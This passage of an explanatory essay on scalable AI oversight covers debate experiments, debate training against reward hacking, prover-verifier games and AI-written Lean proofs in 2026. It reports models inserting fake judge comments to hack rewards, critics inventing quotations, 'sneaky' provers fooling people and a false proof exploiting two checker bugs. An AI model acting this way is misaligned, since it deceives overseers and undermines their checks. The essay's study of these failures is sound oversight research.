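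*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, one arguing for each statement, in three turns of at most 100 words. The judges lacked expertise in the subject, rather than access to a text. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about the subject. AI models also judged the debates, but the researchers did not give them any beliefs first.

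| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, individually | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, by majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People who heard from a single consultant got slightly worse, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

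The gain for people is real but less impressive than it looks. Individuals ended up less than eight points above the 50% expected from guessing, and the debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. Carro and colleagues found that confident judgements were more accurate. Accuracy was 74.0% for judgements made with at least 75% confidence, against 61.3% for all judgements. An overseer could accept only confident verdicts, though a threshold of 85% left only 27.6% of the judgements.

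The title's contrast with AI also needs qualifying, because most of the model judges already knew the answers, so debate could do little except confuse them. When the researchers instructed half of the model judges to hold a false belief, the models started near 50%, as people did. Debate then raised GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%, but it did not improve Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5.2.

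Carro and colleagues also tested juries. Voting helped human juries, but discussion after the debate added nothing. Among model juries, seven judges did no better than three. In panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered members switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models improved through discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%. One would expect this difference if copies of one model share their mistakes.

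### When the gap in ability grows

An overseer that can supervise a slightly stronger AI may fail with a much stronger one. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) studied this with four games between models of different ability: a debate, the party game Mafia (in which some players secretly work against the rest), a search for back doors hidden in code, and a war game. The models were rated on the Elo scale from chess, where a player rated 400 points higher is expected to win about ten games out of eleven.

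They then estimated how often people could control a much stronger system through a chain of models, in which each trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. For a gap of 400 points, the best chains succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% with back doors and 9.4% in the war game. The rates fell as the final AI became stronger.

Debate did best by a wide margin, but it still failed half the time, which is far from the reliability a safety case needs. The figures depend on how well Elo ratings from today's models describe later ones. They also come from models assigned roles in a game, and an AI with its own aims might behave differently.

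### Debate as a training signal

Debate was originally proposed as a way to train AI, but most experiments have only run debates between models that were already trained. In 2023, Anthropic trained Claude 2 to win debates about QuALITY stories, with another version of Claude 2 as the judge. Bowman reported that the judge became more accurate as the debaters improved. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes that experiment as showing no significant gain, and reports the first significant gain, of about four percentage points. The judge could not see the stories in either experiment.

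Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran the most informative test so far. They wanted to know whether debate prevents reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit mistakes in its reward signal instead of doing the task. The model in training belonged to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems with known answers, which the researchers used only to measure results. One training step went like this:

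1. Alice, a copy of the model, solves the problem and writes out her solution. Her private reasoning stays hidden.
2. Bob, another copy, reads the solution and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. If six votes favour her, she receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25.
4. Both results update the one model that plays both parts.

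Without Bob, the judge's scores kept rising while Alice's accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to add fake judge comments to her answers, and about 90% of her answers contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, the judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. Her best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with Bob and 72.6% without him. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the true answers.

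Two points is a small gain and, as the researchers say, the estimated 99.9% probability that debate was better is too confident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent. The lasting accuracy matters more, because on a task without known answers, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and would probably train past that point.

Other ways of making the judge's work easier failed. Having the judge choose the better of two solutions sped up reward hacking. Asking Alice for short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time lowered peak accuracy and made the later decline worse. The simplest kind of decomposition therefore did poorly here, although Alice chose the steps and was rewarded for making them convincing.

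Training did not make the debates honest. The researchers told Bob to confirm correct solutions but rewarded him for winning, and late in training he rarely conceded. When they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fifty words, Bob invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice rebut Bob helped this weak judge, but she wrote in capital letters and made accusations. Alice's solutions still improved. That improvement is enough if developers only want a better model, but a bank using such a debate to decide about one memo would be reading fabrications.

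Without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length, and Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. Wells and colleagues (2026) saw such exploitation when they trained smaller models on easier mathematics problems. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues' model had almost mastered its problems at the start, and think this is why that team weakened it by limiting its reasoning. The difference in set-up may explain the different results, but neither study tested that.

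Training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated one in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). For each of 28 questions, its researchers sampled 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. They then calculated the results if each side always used whichever of several attempts a weaker judge scored highest. On programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge scored highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed this. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles, but reduced accuracy on proofs in Lean.

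Choosing the strongest critiques made no clear difference compared with an ordinary critique. This leaves open whether competition between two improving players matters, or only having a second opinion. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic who did not train alongside Alice helped no more than having no critic. The two results may differ because 28 questions are too few to reveal a small effect, or because picking among existing critiques can't produce a new strategy as training can. Arcadia Alignment also switched off the model's private reasoning to save money, so its critics often listed several false flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge had stopped trusting them.

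All of these protocols are much simpler than the ones with theoretical guarantees. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models on prover-estimator debate, using long texts with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions. The proof that a good strategy exists for the estimator evidently doesn't ensure that training will find it.

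Few of these models had any incentive to deceive. In one test, Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction because correct answers were the easier way to win. They call this a mild stress test. An instruction to lie also doesn't reproduce exploration hacking.

### Critics and provers

Critiques written by a model can help people even without a debate. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that people who read a model's critiques of a summary noticed about 50% more flaws, including some that other people had planted to mislead them. When McAleese and colleagues (2024) tested CriticGPT on code with naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred its critiques to those of human contractors in 63% of cases. Like other critics, CriticGPT sometimes invented flaws.

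Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language, where no kernel can check the steps. They first trained a verifier to list a proof's flaws and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, using scores from human experts. Because a verifier can give the right score while inventing flaws, they also trained it with a second checker that judged whether the listed flaws were real. The average quality of the verifier's critiques, as rated by that checker, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The verifier then supplied the reward for training the model that wrote the proofs.

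The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, using a large amount of computation on each problem. Li and colleagues compare the system's training to debate, but the scores measure the whole system, so we can't tell from them how much the second checker contributed.

Prover-verifier training lies between debate and formal proof. As with a formal proof, one prover must convince a verifier, but the verifier is a model that learns to recognise good arguments and can be fooled. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) compared several ways to arrange the questions and answers, using a toy problem about whether two graphs have the same structure and a task in which language models check whether a program is correct. Their verifiers could learn to ask useful questions,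 but no theorem guaranteed that a trained verifier would reject false claims the way a proof checker's kernel does.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained "helpful" and "sneaky" provers on school-level mathematics problems. The helpful prover was rewarded for correct solutions that a small verifier accepted, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The verifier trained on solutions from both and became harder to fool over several rounds.

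The researchers also gave the solutions to people with little time to check them. People made nearly twice as many mistakes judging solutions from a model trained only to get the right answer as they did with a less heavily trained model. Training against the verifier made the helpful prover's solutions easier for people to judge, but the prover was less accurate than a model trained only for correctness. As the sneaky prover's training went on, people got worse at spotting its mistakes, even though the small verifier got better at it.

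## What happened when AI-written formal proofs were accepted in 2026?

The verifiers in those experiments were people or trained models, and a skilful prover could fool them. In 2026 AI systems wrote very long formal proofs for a kernel to check, some for results that nobody had proved before. They wrote the proofs in Lean, a programming language that can also be used to state and prove theorems. Most of the proofs built on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that mathematicians maintain.

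A Lean proof from an untrusted author needs more checking than compiling the file without errors. Lean lets an author mark a step as unfinished or add a new axiom, so someone has to confirm that the proof does neither. Lean files can also contain programs that run during compilation, and a hostile one could interfere with the check. Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator, which compares the theorem with a trusted statement, looks for extra axioms and checks the proof with Lean's kernel. People can also export the proof as plain data and run it through independently written checkers, such as nanoda.

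| Date in 2026 | Claim | Checks it passed | What people still had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | The Collatz conjecture is false | Lean's kernel and an outdated copy of nanoda | Expose the false proof and repair the kernel |
| August | Fermat's Last Theorem, from a known proof | Comparator and nanoda | Confirm a one-line statement |
| 8 September | A smooth fluid flow can break down | Lean's kernel | Compare the Lean proof with the paper |
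| 26 October | Yang–Mills theory exists | None in public | Judge 1,147 pages |
| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis | Lean's kernel and several other checkers | Confirm the statement and understand the proof |

### A false proof that two checkers accepted

The Collatz conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep applying the same rule, which is to halve the number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

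On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "false", from which any statement follows. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained in a post-mortem that the kernel omitted a check when it processed one elaborate kind of definition (quoted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). The developers pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report and then released corrected versions.

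Nanoda made the missing check, but the old copy had an unrelated fault, and the false proof exploited both faults. Nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before the fault in Lean was reported. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggested that AI models had recently become good enough to find such faults.

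This weakens a common argument for using several checkers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. That is a good defence against accidents, but a hostile prover can write one proof that exploits a different bug in each checker. De Moura concludes that independent checkers still help, since this proof needed two separate faults, but that people must keep all of them up to date. Some checkers are also less independent than they look. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the kernel because its developers had copied that part of the kernel's design.

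Three days before Kumar published his proof, Lean (2026) released a repair for another fault, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a malicious program running alongside the kernel could exploit that fault, so comparator was safe from it. Comparator did not protect against the Collatz fault, however, and the notes for a later release of Lean list several more repairs, including some for faults that could also let a false proof past comparator unless people used a second checker. Other proof assistants have had such bugs too, as the Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out. Kernels with fewer features, such as the 300-line checker for Metamath, have fewer places for bugs.

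De Moura stresses that the mistake was in the program, not in Lean's underlying theory. The false proof was discovered within days, which is encouraging, but a claimed refutation of a famous conjecture gets close scrutiny. A proof that a bank's sorting routine works would get very little, and a hostile AI could have exploited the same faults in such a proof.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 29,511 pieces

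Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. In 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, translated a simplified version of his proof into Lean in 11 days, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic (2026) reports that the Lean proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, 2.5 million of them automatically generated boilerplate. The Lean proof uses only three standard axioms, and the checkers comparator and nanoda both accepted it.

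Claude posted each theorem as a "card" in a shared graph that showed which theorems depended on which, and added each proof once the system had accepted it. This is recursive decomposition with a kernel in place of the human judge. It avoids the lawyer's difficulty with the 40 clauses because the kernel also checks that the smaller theorems together imply the larger one. A badly chosen intermediate theorem could waste Claude's time but couldn't lead people to accept a false conclusion.

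Since mathematicians already accepted the theorem, the project was mainly a test of whether an AI could write a formal proof on this scale. Anthropic also describes a new result by Claude about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to prime numbers. Two of the company's mathematicians examined the argument while a colleague worked with Claude on a Lean version, which passed comparator. They could use the Lean version to confirm the result and their own reading to understand it.

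### The Navier–Stokes proof and its paper

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars to anyone who settles whether a smooth flow must stay smooth or its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced a proof that a flow can break down in this way. About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model, working together, had a proof about 88 hours after the project began. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, took 17 more hours to write and check a Lean version. The company published the Lean code and a paper, and does not intend to claim the prize.

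The official problem has four versions, A to D, and OpenAI's proof establishes C and D. A smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. The official wording allows such a force, so the result counts, but the proof leaves open whether a fluid can break down without one. Even in mathematics, people have to read the exact statement to know what a proof has settled. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result in November.

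In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's Lean code with its paper and found that the two contain different arguments. They first show how this can happen with a school-level example, the true claim that $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that writes $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which equals $-1$ at $x = 0$, while $p(0) = 1$. When they asked the model to translate the argument into Lean, it used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and produced a valid proof. The kernel rightly accepted the Lean proof, but the argument they had supplied was still wrong.

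An AI doing this kind of translation revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it. Nothing in the process compares the result with the original argument. If that argument contains an error, the AI has to depart from it to get the code accepted.

One difference in the Navier–Stokes proof concerns an estimate for an operation $N^{-1}$, which undoes differentiation in a fixed direction. Write $\|G\|_{C^r}$ for the largest absolute value that a function $G$ or any of its derivatives up to order $r$ takes. The paper and the closest Lean theorem then give, respectively,

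$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \quad\text{and}\quad \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m \|F\|_{C^{m+5}}.$$

The paper's estimate requires a bound on four extra derivatives of $F$, and the Lean theorem requires a bound on five. Both arguments break $F$ into waves and add up their contributions over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies $k$. The paper's contributions shrink like $|k|^{-3}$, which is just fast enough for the total to be finite, because the number of grid points at distance about $r$ grows in proportion to $r$ and the total therefore behaves like the sum of $r^{-2}$. The Lean proof uses the fifth derivative to make the contributions shrink like $|k|^{-4}$. Its estimate is weaker but is enough for the final theorem. The kernel would accept the Lean proof even if the paper's sharper estimate were wrong.

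The other detailed example is an estimate of how pressure affects the difference between two solutions. The Lean proof uses a different method and its estimate contains an extra quantity, so neither estimate clearly implies the other. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

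Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than deciding whether any given program will stop. That rules out a method that works for every text, but people can still compare one paper with one Lean library. Bastounis and colleagues did this, partly with help from GPT-6 Astra, and describe the work as delicate and very time-consuming.

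The theorem can therefore pass the check even though the check doesn't cover the explanation that comes with it. If the AI gave the bank a sorting routine with a proof and a note on how the routine works, the proof would cover only the routine. An engineer who later relied on the note to change the routine could introduce a mistake, so the bank would need a new proof after every change.

### Papers without a complete formal proof

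On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by AI. A day later it withdrew three of them, because a sign error in one invalidated an argument and a construction that the other two used. According to The Indian Express, 300 of the main results in the remaining 719 have Lean versions, about 42%. For the others, people have to read the argument or take it on trust. A kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign. But an AI translating the paper into Lean might have corrected the sign without saying so, as GPT-6 Astra did with the factors of the polynomial, leaving the error in the paper.

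On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory. Physicists have long used the theory to describe the forces between elementary particles, but mathematicians want to know whether it has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI has not published the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with it and, the Hindustan Times reports, wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it.

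In this case, five people, rather than a kernel, checked the proof, and nobody else can repeat their check. Publishing the proof would let more people look for mistakes. A formal version would let anyone repeat the check by machine, but people would first have to agree on a formal definition of what it means for the theory to exist. That is a much longer and more delicate task than stating Fermat's Last Theorem.

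### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He published about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note instead of a paper. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he said a full written version would be unreadable.

The hypothesis states that if the zeta function $\zeta(s)$ equals zero and $s$ is not one of the numbers $-2, -4, -6, \ldots$, then the real part of $s$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}$. The points where $\zeta(s) = 0$ determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

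The formal statement is short, but it relies on the definition of $\zeta$. When the real part of $s$ is greater than 1, $\zeta(s)$ is the sum of $1/n^s$ over the positive whole numbers $n$. Elsewhere this sum does not converge in the sense Lean uses, and mathematicians extend the function by other means. Mathlib assigns the value 0 to any infinite sum that does not converge. So if someone defined $\zeta$ as this sum for every $s$, the formal function would equal 0 at $s = \tfrac{1}{4}$, and an AI could give a valid proof that the "Riemann hypothesis" was false.

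Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already reported adding zeta functions and a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib. People who had no part in Alpöge and Claude's proof had therefore written the statement before the proof existed. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement.

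The day after the announcement, two organisations that support Lean and Mathlib declared that they had "full confidence" in the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they exported the proof as inert data, so that no code hidden in the library could affect the result, and ran it through Lean's kernel and several checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. This addresses the kind of fault that let the Collatz "disproof" through, but the guarantee still assumes that the underlying theory is consistent and that the computer runs the checker correctly.

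Other mathematicians repeated parts of the work. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo compiled the library's 175,187 files and checked which axioms the theorems used, according to TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean*. The checker Nanoda accepted all 1,484,729 declarations (individual definitions and theorems). Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of further checks, which the Russian report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) summarises. On 22 November two of these were still running, including a second pass by Lean's own kernel over the exported proof. The organisations had declared full confidence before all the extra checks finished, but several other checkers had already accepted the whole proof.

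The official statement covers the original Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's library also includes a claimed proof of a more general version, for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. The tools in Sutherland's log matched all five main theorems to their intended statements.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time. The Collatz case shows that this can happen with two checkers, but more than two checked this proof, and their developers had just fixed the known faults. The proof is very unlikely to be wrong. If it were, its conclusion would not make anyone suspicious, because most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis.

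On the same day, mathematicians learned of a rival proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, a 900-page draft written without AI. He had shared it with some mathematicians months earlier, and they are still working through it, whereas the AI-written proof, which nobody could read, took machines about a day.

By December the open questions about Alpöge's proof concerned the prize and how the proof works. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, said that the prize rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that any award would have to wait until formal verification was complete. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. Alpöge has promised to write it up properly. He warned that his account of Claude's part of the argument relied on a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense". Anyone who wants to understand the proof's ideas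 therefore still depends on explanations that no kernel has checked.

The Riemann proof is a good demonstration of proof-gated acceptance because people could accept it without trusting either Alpöge or Claude. It doesn't show how the scheme would work with an AI that withholds proofs. In September, OpenAI set its agents to work on every open Millennium problem, then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes. Nobody can tell from the proofs it published whether the agents could have solved any of those other problems.

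### Why programs are harder than theorems

Proving a theorem in Lean is easier to arrange when mathematicians already agree on what the statement means, and programmers rarely have such an agreement. Cade Metz, in the New York Times, describes several companies that want to use AI to prove that software has no dangerous bugs, among them Axiom, Logical Intelligence, Anthropic and OpenAI. Experts need years to do this by hand, and the companies hope to do it in hours or days. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who co-founded one of these start-ups, argues that the methods that worked for open conjectures can also work for software. But somebody first has to write down how the program should behave.

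A compression library written in Lean shows how much can remain outside a proof. One of its main theorems, which the blog kirancodes.me reproduces, covers any data $x$ smaller than a gigabyte and any compression level $\ell$:

$$\mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(x, \ell)) = x.$$

This guarantee is useful because it means that nobody loses data by compressing it. On its own, though, it would also hold for a pair of functions that return their input unchanged and compress nothing. It covers only files made by the library's own compressor. An attacker would send a file made some other way, and the theorem doesn't cover what the decompressor does with it.

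The blog's author had a Claude agent test the library over a weekend with more than 105 million automatically generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code. This is good evidence for the approach, though the result may be partly due to Lean itself, because ordinary Lean programs don't handle memory directly. The agent also found a way to make the library stop working properly, in a part that no specification covered. In addition, it found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that runs compiled Lean programs, which affected every version of Lean released until then.

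The runtime is separate from the kernel, so its error did not make the kernel accept a false theorem. But the theorem describes mathematical functions, while the program people use runs those functions on this runtime. A proof about the bank's sorting routine would therefore have to include a correct model of the runtime, or the bank would have to trust the runtime.

Metz also points out that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application. The bank's staff may require the correct order and contents but not consider what happens when two copies of the routine run at once. An AI could prove within an hour that the routine meets every requirement they wrote, and the routine could still pay a bill twice.

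## How much human work does each scheme need, and can they be combined?

When an AI can find a proof within an hour, most of the work is the time people spend on the requirements. Before AI wrote long proofs, the proof took more work than the requirements.

### What a large proof used to cost

A well-documented case is seL4, the small core of an operating system, which controls what every other program on the machine may do. Its developers used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that its code meets a formal specification. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, and the proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C. The proof was 200,000 lines long, about 27 for each line of code it covered. Design, documentation, programming and proof together took about 25 person-years.

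Toby (2015), writing on the project's mailing list, suspected that this total was behind a claim that proving software correct takes 25 times as much work as writing it without any checks. He thought somebody had compared the 25 person-years with the one person-year that a simple unverified system might take, a comparison he considered meaningless because the two systems differ so much in quality. The total also includes new research. The proof took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into tools and libraries, and the team expected the proof for a second system of the same kind to take six.

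The specification took about four person-months to write, less than 2% of the effort that went into the proof. An AI that wrote the proof would have saved people nearly all of the work, but they would still have had to do more than write the specification once. While proving, the team made some 300 changes to the specification and 200 to a more detailed version of it, about half of them because of bugs in the algorithms or the design. Each time a proof gets stuck, somebody has to decide whether the code or the specification is wrong. If the AI is allowed to decide, it can weaken the specification until the proof goes through.

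Changing the software also took a lot of work. One new feature altered less than 5% of the code, but redoing the proof took about a person-year because the feature broke assumptions that much of the old proof relied on. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report that the team nevertheless kept the proof current for almost a decade. AI could save people much of this work, because they often don't need to change the specification when the code changes.

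### What is left when AI writes the proof

In 2008 the mathematician Thomas Hales estimated that turning one page of textbook mathematics into a machine-checked proof takes about a week of work. At that rate, one person would need several years to formalize a proof of several hundred pages, even if every page were as explicit as a textbook. Claude formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

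The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* separate two jobs an AI can do: turning an ordinary sentence into a formal statement, and finding a proof of it. People have to check only the first, by reading the statement and any definitions it uses. For Fermat's Last Theorem, they read one line out of about 13 million, because the statement needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. By contrast, the seL4 specification has 4,900 lines. Most software will be closer to seL4, because it has to handle many situations that need separate rules.

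Some recent projects have tried to make this reading easier. Dalal, Hemo and colleagues, in *VEIL*, used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to write most of a Lean proof that a cryptographic protocol is secure. They prepared a document for auditors, because nothing guarantees that the Lean statements match their paper or any program based on it. The auditors need to know both the subject and Lean. zkSecurity, a security firm that formalised another protocol with AI tools, acknowledges that a reader still needs to know some cryptography to see why the proved results matter.

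Directing the work no longer takes a specialist in formal proof. *btc verified formalizing the bitcoin protocol* (2026) is by a software engineer with little experience of formal verification. AI wrote all of his Lean code, while he guided the decisions and looked at every line. He calls the work a "science project", and a beginner who has looked at every definition may still miss a subtle mistake in one. Outsiders can contribute more safely when an expert has already fixed the statements to be proved. In Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Alex Kontorovich describes how software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend helped to formalise the prime number theorem. His blueprint divided the proof into separate goals, so the volunteers didn't need to understand the whole argument. Nobody had to trust them, because Lean checked each piece.

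### Counting judgements in a debate

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob either objects that an argument is too sensitive or picks a subclaim at random, and a person makes one judgement at the end of each run. Suppose every claim splits into 99 subclaims, there are three levels, and Alice must keep the sensitivity to 4 or less. The full tree has $99^3 = 970{,}299$ leaves. Judging them all at five minutes each would take one person about 45 years of full-time work.

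A single run catches a false claim with probability at least $1/4^3 = 1/64$. The chance that $r$ runs all miss it satisfies

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{64}\right)^r \le \delta \quad \text{whenever} \quad r \ge 64 \ln(1/\delta).$$

The number of judgements is therefore 64 times a factor that grows only logarithmically as the accepted chance of missing a lie shrinks. Cutting that chance to 1% takes 293 runs, or about three days of judging, and cutting it to one in a million takes 878. The number also grows slowly with the size of the task. A task with 99 times as many leaves needs one more level, and so four times as many judgements.

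Real judges make mistakes, and a single lost run is enough to reject Alice's claim. If the judge makes a random mistake 1% of the time, an honest Alice has only about a 5% chance of winning all 293 runs. The bank could ask two more people whenever the judge rules against her and go with the majority. This adds only a few judgements and cuts the risk of rejecting a true claim from 95% to about 6%, provided that the three people's mistakes are independent.

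Checking that each split is valid may take more human time than checking the leaves. If Alice always splits a given claim the same way, and Bob chooses among the 66 subclaims she says are true, the 293 runs pass through about 350 different splits. If a person needs 15 minutes to decide whether 99 subclaims settle a claim, checking the splits takes nearly 90 hours, while checking the leaves takes about 24.

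The bank could reduce this work by approving a type of split once, such as "most of the correct published papers support it", and refusing any split of an unfamiliar type. Someone would still have to check that Alice had listed all the papers. A person could instead look at a split only when Bob objects to it, but then Bob would need the skill to notice a bad split, and one attraction of the protocol is that it requires little skill from him.

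Alice also works out of sight. In each run she has to answer 99 subclaims at each of three levels, 297 in all, and the theorem counts every human judgement she needs to answer them. As with a single prover, the saving disappears unless she has already learned to predict what people would say.

With this much overhead, the protocol makes sense only for very large arguments. The bank's memo might contain forty small claims, and the manager would do better to check them all. In training, a single run for each question might be enough. *How to Avoid Debate* gives the example of a model that learns to write legal contracts. Without the protocol, a person would have to read a whole contract to produce one training label. With it, they would make one judgement and three splits. In the worst case, however, a run penalises a false claim only about one time in 64, so the model would need many questions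 to learn from.

### Demonstrations instead of judgements

In amplification, people show how to split a question and combine the answers, and a model learns to do the same. If one demonstration, with its subquestions and final answer, takes ten minutes, ten thousand would take about 1,700 hours, close to a working year. The amount of human work would be the same however many questions the trained model went on to answer.

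The 2018 experiment by Christiano and colleagues doesn't show how many human demonstrations amplification needs, because a program stood in for the person. The number presumably depends on how varied the questions are. OpenAI's book summariser needed only one way of splitting, because splitting by section worked for every book. But a model trained on examples of the bank's manager assessing software projects has learned little about how to assess a drug trial. The human work also continues as the AI improves, because harder questions need to be split in ways nobody has demonstrated yet.

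Recursive reward modelling needs people to judge finished work. At each stage, they must judge enough of it to train a model that predicts how they would judge the rest. Earlier AIs help them, so each judgment may take less time than an unaided review, but every new kind of task needs a new set of judgments.

| | What people do | Who can do it | What makes the work grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-gated acceptance | Read the specification and its definitions | Someone who knows the formal language and the subject | More requirements |
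| Debate with the sensitivity rule | Judge one small claim per run and check the splits | Someone who knows the subject of that claim | Deeper or more sensitive arguments |
| Amplification | Give demonstrations during training | Someone who can split questions in that field | New kinds of question |
| Recursive reward modelling | Give verdicts during training | Someone who can judge the work with an AI's help | New kinds of task |

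A debate can use ordinary experts, but it may need many kinds because Bob picks his path at random. One run may end with a question for a lawyer and the next with one for a statistician. A specification needs fewer people, but they are harder to find.

None of these amounts rises just because the AI becomes more capable, but each judgement may become less valuable. In a 2026 interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the founding paper on debate, gave an example from Go. A program trained only to beat an opponent of fixed strength soon learns bad moves that work on that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong one. A human judge is also an opponent of fixed strength, and asking her for more judgements doesn't make her stronger. Formal proof avoids this problem because a kernel without bugs doesn't become easier to fool as the prover improves.

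Irving also said that current models can manage only a couple of turns of adversarial reasoning before their accuracy declines. The three-level debate above may therefore be more than they can do well, regardless of how much human time it would take.

### Proofs inside a debate

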